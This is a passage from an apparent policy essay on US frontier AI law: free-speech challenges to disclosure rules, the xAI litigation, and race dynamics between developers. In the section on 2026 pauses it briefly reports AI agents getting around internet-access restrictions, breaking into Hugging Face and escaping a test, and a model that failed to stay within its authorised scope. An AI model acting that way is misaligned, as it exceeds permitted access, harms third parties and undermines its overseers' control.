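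The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, but that balance may not last. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues cited a *Politico* report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting, leave stricter state laws in place, and add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

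## Compelled disclosure and freedom of speech

In the US, a company needs the government's approval to sell a new medicine but not to print a newspaper article. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that make people get permission before they speak. Some opponents of AI safety rules argue that a frontier model is more like the article than the medicine, so the state censors a developer when it stops a release. They also argue that a duty to publish risk assessments violates the developer's right to stay silent.

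Free speech arguments are narrower than the general coercion objection, but a developer can win a lawsuit with them. If a judge agrees that a rule restricts or compels protected speech, the government has to justify the rule, and good evidence of risk to third parties may not be enough.

### From source code to model weights

The argument about publication comes from disputes over encryption. In the 1990s, American export rules on strong encryption software required Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, to get a licence before posting his encryption program, Snuffle, on the internet. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held by two votes to one that his source code was protected speech because programmers use source code to explain ideas to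 each other. The panel found the licensing rules an unlawful prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no reliable deadline and no court reviewing their decisions.

The panel's opinion has no legal force. The government settled with Bernstein before the full Ninth Circuit could rule, according to an article in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security. Other courts have still cited the opinion widely. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another case about encryption exports, the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is an "expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas". But it sent the case back to a lower court without ruling that Peter Junger, the law professor who had sued, could publish his programs. The government could still try to justify the rules there on national-security grounds.

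A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did. The government can therefore restrict code that is speech for reasons unrelated to the ideas it expresses, if the government's interest is important enough and the rule doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

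Model weights are harder to call speech than source code is. Programmers write source code and other programmers read it, but training produces billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation. The First Amendment can still protect numbers that nobody can read, as it does with a digital recording of a song. But the recording reproduces something a musician chose to express, whereas a developer doesn't know most of what its model will write.

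Defenders of constitutional protection therefore rely more on what models produce. Another Lawfare essay argues that large language models are "models of expressive activity" and clearly qualify for the strongest protection, though it adds that they could still be regulated. *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, from the policy group TechFreedom, argues that states have only narrow room to regulate. Readers' rights are probably the best reason to take this side seriously. A law that forbade chatbots to criticise the president would limit what citizens can read, whether or not a chatbot counts as a speaker.

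The law professor Peter Salib replies that the law protects speech only when a protected speaker is communicating, and that a model isn't a protected speaker. He would give its outputs the weaker protection that courts give to tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. That protection would probably still defeat a ban on outputs that criticise the president, because such a ban has no legitimate purpose, while allowing limits on help with biological weapons.

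Courts have barely begun to consider whether AI models and their output are speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, and wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. This is one trial judge's preliminary view of a companion chatbot. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether publishing a frontier model's weights is speech.

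Critics of SB 1047 used both the argument about weights and the argument about outputs. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written for Lawfare by legal scholars who disagreed about the bill's merits, called the First Amendment criticism "quite weak". In comments to the federal government on open models, Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) claimed that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict their publication and use. The civil-liberties group CDT (2024) said more cautiously that the government might need to tailor its measures to satisfy the First Amendment. Even some people who want courts to protect frontier AI are dissatisfied with the encryption precedents. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants lawyers to find better test cases and "move beyond 'code is speech'".

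The argument that releasing weights is speech hardly affects SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, because they don't give officials power to stop a dangerous release. It matters much more for the FRONTIER Act, under which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days before any court reviewed the evidence. A developer could compare that delay with the lack of court review in *Bernstein* if releasing weights is speech, but if weights are only a product, it could still complain about unfair procedure, though not about censorship.

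The government's reason for an order would also matter. Suspending a model because it breaks into computers on its own would target what the model does, as in *Corley*. If the government instead suspended a model for explaining how to make a pathogen, it would be targeting information that a person would read, and the order would be harder to describe as content-neutral. Such an order might still survive even a demanding test, because few government interests are stronger than preventing mass deaths.

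### How courts test a duty to disclose

The constitutional law on compelled disclosure begins with a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisement. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, told potential clients that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court allowed the state to require the missing information. Most disclosure laws pass the resulting test, known as the *Zauderer* test. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that it permits a compelled disclosure that is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

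*Zauderer* applies only to commercial speech, which includes advertising and, according to some courts, other information closely connected to a sale. Commercial speech that doesn't qualify for *Zauderer* usually gets intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires that the state have a substantial interest and that the law directly advance it without being more extensive than necessary. A law that dictates the content of noncommercial speech normally faces strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive because the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

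A judge has to decide whether a required statement is commercial speech and, if it is, whether *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* applies. Judges disagree on both points. Some apply *Zauderer* to almost any factual disclosure by a business, while a minority would limit it to disclosures that prevent deception.

The Supreme Court narrowed *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post a notice saying the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because the notice concerned the state's services, not the centres' own, and partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies have since argued that a disclosure can be accurate and still too controversial for *Zauderer*'s lenient test. The Ninth Circuit has rejected cancer warnings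 about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of two California laws about online companies. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required social media companies to report how they dealt with categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges suggested that the state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies, but thought this law also made them take positions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses to write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful content and how they would reduce the risk. California pointed out that these reports would be confidential, but the judges still applied strict scrutiny because the state was making companies write down opinions about other people's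 speech.

The Ninth Circuit has been more receptive to laws that require companies to report plain facts. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), it classified Oregon's required reports on drug prices as commercial speech. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on 9 November 2026, a divided panel ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the panel let the state demand figures for a company's own emissions, but found that a duty to report on climate-related financial risk was likely unconstitutional. The risk reports would have required companies to predict future laws and lawsuits and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy.

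| What the company must disclose | Ninth Circuit case | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it moderates hate speech, misinformation and similar material | *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| How its service may expose children to harmful content | *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| Drug prices and related economic facts | *Stolfi* (2025) | A commercial-speech test; the court left open which | Allowed |
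| Emissions from its own operations and purchased energy | *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (2026) | *Central Hudson* | Allowed for now |
| Emissions of its suppliers and customers | *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (2026) | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |
| Financial risks from climate change | *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (2026) | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |

The climate ruling isn't final. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) notes that the ruling concerns only preliminary orders and that either side could ask the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court to reconsider it.

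### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The nearest test for AI companies is a lawsuit over AB 2013, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law concerns training data rather than frontier safety. It requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to train it. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it contained copyrighted or personal information. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, called the law modest on its face.

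Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025 to block California's AI training data law. It claimed that the law takes trade secrets without compensation, compels speech and is too vague (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). It also argued that California wanted to influence the viewpoints of xAI's models by exposing biased training data.

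On 4 March 2026 the federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) gives extracts from his decision. He reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Someone with a medical question, for example, may want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He found no attempt in the law's text to control outputs, and noted that the phrase about bias that xAI quoted came from a labour federation supporting the bill, not from a legislator.

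Bernal seemed inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer* because the case was so far from misleading advertising. He said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. On vagueness, he noted that a precise list of topics followed the words "high-level summary", and that xAI had easily used "dataset", a word it claimed was unclear, in its own complaint. However, he thought the company had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning on free speech, since later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that the law required too much.

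In its appeal, xAI called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California wants a more lenient test than Bernal's. Together with 28 scholars and civil society groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief supporting the state. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a separate brief arguing that large developers control information the public needs as consumers and citizens. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a news organisation that is suing OpenAI, filed a third brief. Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit* says that OpenAI and Anthropic are complying with the law. If so, compliance is probably not ruinous, although a company doesn't lose its right to object because its competitors comply.

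At a hearing on 18 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited the court's rulings on drug prices and climate disclosure (Atkins 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). Judges' questions do not reliably predict their decisions, and the court appears not to have ruled by the start of December. Even a win for California would settle only whether the law stays in force while the case continues.

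The court's reasoning could matter more than the result. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A ruling for xAI on trade-secret or vagueness grounds would probably threaten them less.

### Frameworks, incident reports and opinions about catastrophe

No one appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 as of the start of December 2026. This is poor evidence that the laws are constitutional, because two of them haven't taken effect and some of the companies best placed to sue have little wish to. OpenAI, for example, endorsed SB 315, the Illinois bill, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

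The duty to publish a safety framework has a reasonable defence in *X Corp.*, where the judges were willing to let a state require disclosure of existing policies. A framework describes how a company handles its own product, and the company decides what the policy is. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 loosely to securities law, which requires companies to inform the public without the government judging which investments are good. But a developer that considers talk of AI catastrophe absurd would still have to publish a policy for managing one, under headings chosen by the state. It could argue that this requires it to treat a contested idea as serious. Its case would be weaker if the headings covered only what the company does.

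Confidential incident reports are the least exposed to a free speech challenge. A report that somebody stole a model's weights and people were hurt as a result describes a past event in the company's own operations, much like an emissions figure. *What you don't know can hurt you*, a post on the legal blog partoftheappeal, interprets the drug-price ruling as reserving strict scrutiny for government reports that contain a political or ideological statement. On that reading, incident reports should face an easier test. Confidentiality is of limited help, though, because it didn't save the reports in *NetChoice*, and a report that customers never see is hard to defend as information for customers. A state would do better to justify the reports by its need to investigate accidents.

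A disclosure duty is most likely to fail in court if it makes a company state an opinion about catastrophic risk. SB 53 comes close to this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Like the climate-risk reports in *Sanchez*, these assessments concern uncertain future events about which informed people disagree, as Amodei's 25% estimate and Huang's dismissal show. If a court decided that the summaries weren't commercial speech, California would have to satisfy strict scrutiny.

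California would have some good replies. The assessment concerns the developer's own product, and the law doesn't prescribe its conclusion, so a company that finds the danger negligible can say so. Preventing mass deaths is also a stronger interest than informing investors. California would have more trouble showing that nothing less restrictive would work, because the judges in *Sanchez* thought the state could have encouraged voluntary disclosure instead. A court might want more evidence than the legislature's bare finding that voluntary reporting was inconsistent.

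Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements. A law could require a developer to publish which tests it ran, how the model scored and which safeguards it used, without requiring it to say whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Such a law would be easier to defend, but the public may learn less from raw scores than from the judgement of people who understand them.

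A developer that defeats a disclosure duty could also end up facing a more coercive rule. One alternative the *Sanchez* judges suggested to California was regulating emissions directly. The AI equivalent would be a law requiring particular safeguards, which would let the company keep its opinions private but give it much less control over how it runs its business.

### Vague powers and disfavoured speech

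A government could also use safety powers to punish a company for its models' output. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the executive branch can already impose heavy sanctions on AI companies without a specific statute, a clear threshold or published reasons. A president could call a model dangerous when the real complaint is that it is "too woke" or spreads misinformation, and a company that never learns the official reason can't easily challenge it in court. Cato also cites the Federal Trade Commission's plan to treat ideological bias in AI as a deceptive practice.

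In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a law against algorithmic discrimination. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, reports that the company said it would have to change the outputs of its chatbot Grok to match the state's positions on contested subjects. The Colorado law isn't a frontier-safety law, and Akerman contrasts it with SB 315, which has no rules about what developers' models should say.

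Supporters of safety rules can reply that regulating a dangerous product is different from regulating speech, even when a speaker makes the product. A newspaper has to obey fire regulations because they have nothing to do with its articles. Similarly, the state can act against a model that breaks into hospital computers, whatever political views its outputs express.

This reply works well for a rule that specifies the danger, but poorly for a power to stop any model an official considers unsafe. The American definition of catastrophic risk sets thresholds for deaths and property damage, so it gives an official little excuse to restrict a model because of opinions in its output. Europe's definition of systemic risk includes effects on society as a whole and would give an American official much more room to do so. The FRONTIER Act would require written findings and a hearing, which addresses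 part of Cato's complaint, but its definition of an "imminent" risk is still loose.

Cato itself considers it important to reduce the risks of frontier AI, and its argument supports a narrow statute better than no statute. A narrow statute wouldn't stop a president from singling out a disliked company for a real defect that its rivals share. But the company could point to the statute's criteria and ask in court why officials had left its rivals alone.

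## Why voluntary restraint is hard to enforce

The coercion objection doesn't apply to people who agree to be coerced, and several frontier developers now say they want binding rules. They say they would like to build AI more slowly, but a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. If they mean it, a law that slowed every developer would give them something they want but can't get by themselves, and its supporters wouldn't have to rely only on the risk to strangers to justify it.

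### Hardin's pasture and Schelling's hockey players

The American ecologist Garrett Hardin gave this argument its best-known phrase in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined herdsmen who share a pasture. Each keeps all the profit from an animal he adds but shares the cost of overgrazing with the others, so they all go on adding animals until the grass is gone. Hardin distrusted appeals to conscience, because the people who listened would lose out to the people who didn't. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". His example was taxes, which everyone grumbles about but which would favour people without a conscience if they were voluntary.

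Hardin required only that a majority agree, so his phrase allows the coercion of people who voted against the rule. He also used the argument to attack the freedom to have as many children as one likes, which is a warning about how much a majority might try to justify with it.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought Hardin was too pessimistic. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described Swiss villagers and Spanish farmers who had shared meadows and irrigation water for centuries under rules they made themselves. But those communities also watched their members and fined those who broke the rules. Her cases are good evidence that the coercion needn't come from a national government, but not that people can do without it.

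The economist Thomas Schelling described a case closer to business competition in his 1973 essay on hockey helmets. A professional player had fractured his skull at a time when hardly anyone in the league wore a helmet. Another player admitted that going without one was foolish, but said he did it because the others did. He added, "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them."

The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, but it let players who had already turned professional opt out by signing a waiver, and the last of them played without a helmet until 1997. The league could allow this because playing without a helmet mainly endangers the player who does it. A frontier AI developer with a similar waiver would endanger other people and gain an advantage over every company that complied.

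### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers each choose either to restrain themselves, by taking extra time for safety work, or to race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each developer.

| | Second developer restrains | Second developer races |
|---|---|---|
| First developer restrains | 3 for each | 1 for the first, 4 for the second |
| First developer races | 4 for the first, 1 for the second | 2 for each |

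Suppose two AI developers each choose whether to race or hold back, and each scores the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If the second developer holds back, the first gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the second races, the first gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is one point better either way, and the second developer faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see their own position this way. In September 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell after their leaders called for a slowdown.

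If the two companies merely promise to restrain themselves, the payoffs stay the same and each still does better by breaking its promise. But if a company that races can expect to lose more than one point in fines, racing is worth less than 3 against a restrained rival and less than 1 against a racing one, so restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both companies then end up with 3 instead of 2 and neither pays a fine, so each has a reason to want the state's threat, even though it is still a threat.

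The fine has to be larger than the expected penalty because the state won't catch every violation. The fine must exceed 4 points if the chance of detection is 25%, and 20 points if it is 5%. An inspector who raises the chance of detection therefore lets the state use smaller fines.

Suppose one point is worth $100 million. At a 25% chance of detection, the fine must exceed $400 million. California's cap of $1 million per violation would be far too low even if the state caught every violation. The European maximum, which is 600 million for a company with a turnover of 20 billion, would be enough. But neither law punishes racing itself, and a developer's safety framework under SB 53 can permit much of it.

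Opponents of compulsion can reply that real companies compete more than once. Suppose each developer restrains itself as long as the other does, and races forever once the other has raced. A company that races first then gains one point in that round and loses one point in every later round. If there is at least a 50% chance after each round that another will follow, there will be at least one later round on average, so the company can expect no net gain from racing first. Voluntary restraint can then last without any law.

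Voluntary restraint works only if companies can see what the others are doing and none believes that getting ahead once would settle the contest. Both conditions are doubtful for frontier AI. Training happens in private, and a company that expects AI to start building better AI may think a short lead is decisive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) tried to address the first problem by proposing that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. He called this the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

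The state may also be hindering voluntary agreements between AI companies. Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. An opponent of mandatory rules could therefore propose a narrow antitrust exemption as a less coercive remedy and see whether the companies use it.

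Antitrust law exists for a good reason, though. Two petrol stations that agree to raise their prices also escape a prisoner's dilemma, but they gain at their customers' expense, so governments forbid the agreement. The game in the table likewise counts only the payoffs to developers. Those payoffs could give a company reason to welcome a law, but a legislature still needs evidence that slower development is good for everybody else.

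### Companies the bargain doesn't help

The law may not cover both developers. If it covers only the first, the second will race, and the first will restrain itself and get a payoff of 1 instead of the 2 it would have got without the law, while the second gets 4. The public may still be safer with one company racing instead of two, but nobody can justify the law to the first developer as being for its own good. The most obvious uncovered rival is a developer in another country, but a domestic company below the law's size threshold could be one too.

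Even a law that covers everyone can hurt a company that expects to win the race. Suppose the first developer is so far ahead that its payoff is 3.5 when both race and 3 when both restrain themselves. A large enough fine will still make it comply, but it will be half a point worse off than if both had raced, and the state will be coercing it for other people's benefit. Supporters of the rule then have to justify it by the danger to third parties, the argument they were hoping to supplement.

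A harder case is a developer that would gain from the rule but doesn't want it. Its managers may think the danger is imaginary, or believe on principle that a company should answer only for harm it has done. The rule raises this company's payoff from 2 to 3, but the company hasn't agreed to it. Mill thought that a person's own good doesn't justify compelling them, and there is no obvious reason to treat companies differently.

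Hardin would say that a majority of developers is enough. That may be a sensible way to make laws, but the exception in the coercion objection covers only people who consent themselves, so their competitors' consent doesn't count. The hockey league let dissenters opt out, but the state can't, because the other developers are willing to hold back only if everybody does. Mutual benefit is therefore a weak argument to put to a company that doesn't want restraint, though it is a good one to put to companies that do.

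### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Governments tried voluntary commitments first. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. These included testing models before release, letting outsiders take part in the testing, and protecting unreleased model weights. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

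Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that made the commitments on what they had publicly disclosed about each one. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, since it may guard its weights well without saying so, and some secrecy about security is reasonable. But a rival deciding whether to hold back can't tell whether a silent company kept its word, and in the game this uncertainty is nearly as bad as knowing that the company cheated.

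In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52%.

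These scores measure the quality of the frameworks more than compliance, because the criteria require much more than the companies had promised in Seoul. A developer could fully keep its promise and still score 10%. Letting companies write their own thresholds is itself a weakness of voluntary commitments, since they can choose ones they expect to meet. In August 2025 *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before it published details of the safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

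No one had the job of settling that dispute. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) uses a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which requires that other people can see what an organisation does and that a competent body can make it justify itself and impose consequences. The voluntary commitments gave outsiders some information, but the researchers who found a zero could only publish it. Rost rates voluntary commitments the weakest in design of six arrangements for governing AI, although the ratings are one analyst's judgement.

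### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic made an unusually strong promise to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

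Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is close to the reasoning in the table. Anthropic had in effect promised to accept a payoff of 1 when it could have had 2, and it withdrew the promise when competition made that choice look likely. A year earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

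A company that only wanted more revenue would give the same reason, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer regrets racing or is using competition as an excuse. The change is strong evidence that voluntary promises are easy to withdraw, but much weaker evidence that competition forced Anthropic to withdraw this one.

SB 53 had been in force for almost two months by then, but it wouldn't have prevented the change because it lets a developer weaken its framework. The pledge also might not have been in the document that California enforces. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, and describes the company's own policy as the one "for real". If so, a law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise the state as little as possible.

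### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back alone, which no company would do if racing were always the better choice. Most of the work they stopped was training, including pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

| Time in 2026 | Developer | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
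|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it was confident that it had additional safeguards |
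| Autumn | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Axios reported OpenAI's first pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Anthropic announced its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's September pause came after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Later that month, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Amodei's announcement of the six-week delay, which he said was meant to improve the next model's security and alignment.

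In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman said that the September pause had weakened the company's competitive position and that they were unsure what standards their rivals were following.

The pauses are good evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. One explanation is that the break-ins may have made racing worse for OpenAI than stopping, even without a new safety law, because a second attack by its agents could bring lawsuits, criminal investigations and a failed share offering. Opponents of mandatory rules can reasonably claim this as a success for existing law and the market.

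Amodei has a more general reason to think restraint can benefit a developer, which he calls a "race to the top". He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. If a reputation for caution attracts staff and customers worth more than one point in the game, a developer will restrain itself even without the threat of a penalty.

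Yet Amodei says in the same essay, as thezvi quotes it, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The pauses support his caution. They lasted weeks, most came after something had gone wrong, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Most safety rules are meant to make developers hold back before a danger they may never see, but developers are more likely to stop after their own agents have attacked somebody.

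### Does asking for a law count as consent?

Anthropic began asking for much stricter rules four months after it withdrew its pledge. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. Independent experts would test the most capable models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

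On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Three days later, Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators and asked governments to make other frontier companies do the same. In October, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged governments to require outside evaluators to inspect models before release (Leong, 2026, *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI*).

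Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, proposed five principles for a federal law, including independent audits and a limit on how quickly companies may use AI to build more capable AI. One version of that limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his reason for wanting a statute: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." They also note that there were still no new laws 11 weeks after his first essay.

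Like Schelling's hockey player, these companies would accept a restriction that covered everybody, but only an authority over all of them can impose one. A developer that has publicly asked for a law can hardly complain later that the law coerces it without its consent.

But the company's consent covers only that law. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", so nobody could cite his essays in support of the bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, which would ban superintelligent AI permanently. A company also can't consent for its competitors. If three large developers ask for yearly audits, a fourth that opposes the audits still hasn't consented to them.

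Companies also change their minds. According to *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for licensing in 2023, but the company opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and by 2025 was proposing that any federal requirements on AI firms be entirely voluntary. If a mandatory rule were legitimate only because developers had agreed to it, it might stop being legitimate the next time they changed strategy. A supporter of mandatory rules could compare the companies to Ulysses, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he later begged for release. The comparison works for a company that expects to be tempted, but Ulysses had only himself tied up, and a mandatory rule would bind other companies too.

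Critics offer less flattering explanations for the requests. Brennan and colleagues argue that technology companies often support weak rules to head off strong ones. They cite a facial recognition law that Washington state passed with Microsoft's support. The law provided for optional audits when many campaigners wanted to ban police from using the technology. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, made the opposite complaint about Amodei's proposal, calling it "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs while companies with many small custom models can't.

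Sacks has identified a real cost, but Anthropic's June thresholds would exempt almost every company he describes. His suspicion about motives has more merit. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and the leading companies would naturally favor a rule that keeps them ahead.

A company's conduct before a law takes effect is some evidence of its sincerity. Amodei presents Anthropic's delay and its embedded evaluators as early steps towards following his proposals voluntarily. thezvi thinks the companies have done good things here, but doubts that the evaluators have received the employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A statutory right of access would remove some of the companies' discretion over what evaluators can see, so Anthropic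 has good reason to find its own proposal uncomfortable.

### Drunk drivers

In an October interview with The Information, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, compared developers that ask for regulation to drunk drivers who want somebody else to stop the car instead of stopping it themselves, according to a summary by the South Korean broadcaster SBS. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that he was describing companies that ask the government to stop them so that their rivals don't get there first.

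A drunk driver who pulls over ends the danger he was causing, whatever other drivers do. But when an AI developer stops, it loses one point in the game and the public still faces the danger from a rival, which may race harder to win the customers the developer left behind. If Michael thinks such a company could solve the problem by stopping, he hasn't accounted for the rivals he mentions.

Michael's comparison fits some of the dangers better than others. OpenAI could have kept its agents out of Hugging Face without anyone else's cooperation. A company that lets its agents escape from a badly secured test and then asks for legislation deserves roughly the criticism he makes.

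He also raises a fair question about sincerity. Suppose a developer cares so much about the public that racing lowers its own payoff by two points. If its rival holds back, racing is then worth 2 and restraint 3. If its rival races, racing is worth 0 and restraint 1. The developer would therefore stop of its own accord. A developer that keeps racing must care less than that, or believe that stopping alone would do little good. Amodei gives a version of the second reason when he says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That belief serves the commercial interests of a company that sells AI, but it may still be true.

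Even if Michael is right about the companies, his comparison is a poor argument against mandatory rules. If a drunk driver asks somebody to stop the car, it makes sense to stop it and argue about his character afterwards. Governments also forbid drunk driving rather than leaving the decision to drivers, and they test people at the roadside and punish drunk drivers even if they haven't hit anyone. Michael doesn't seem to object to stopping companies either, since he said in the same interview that the government could use export controls against laboratories that don't cooperate.

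### Formal models of pledges and weak rules

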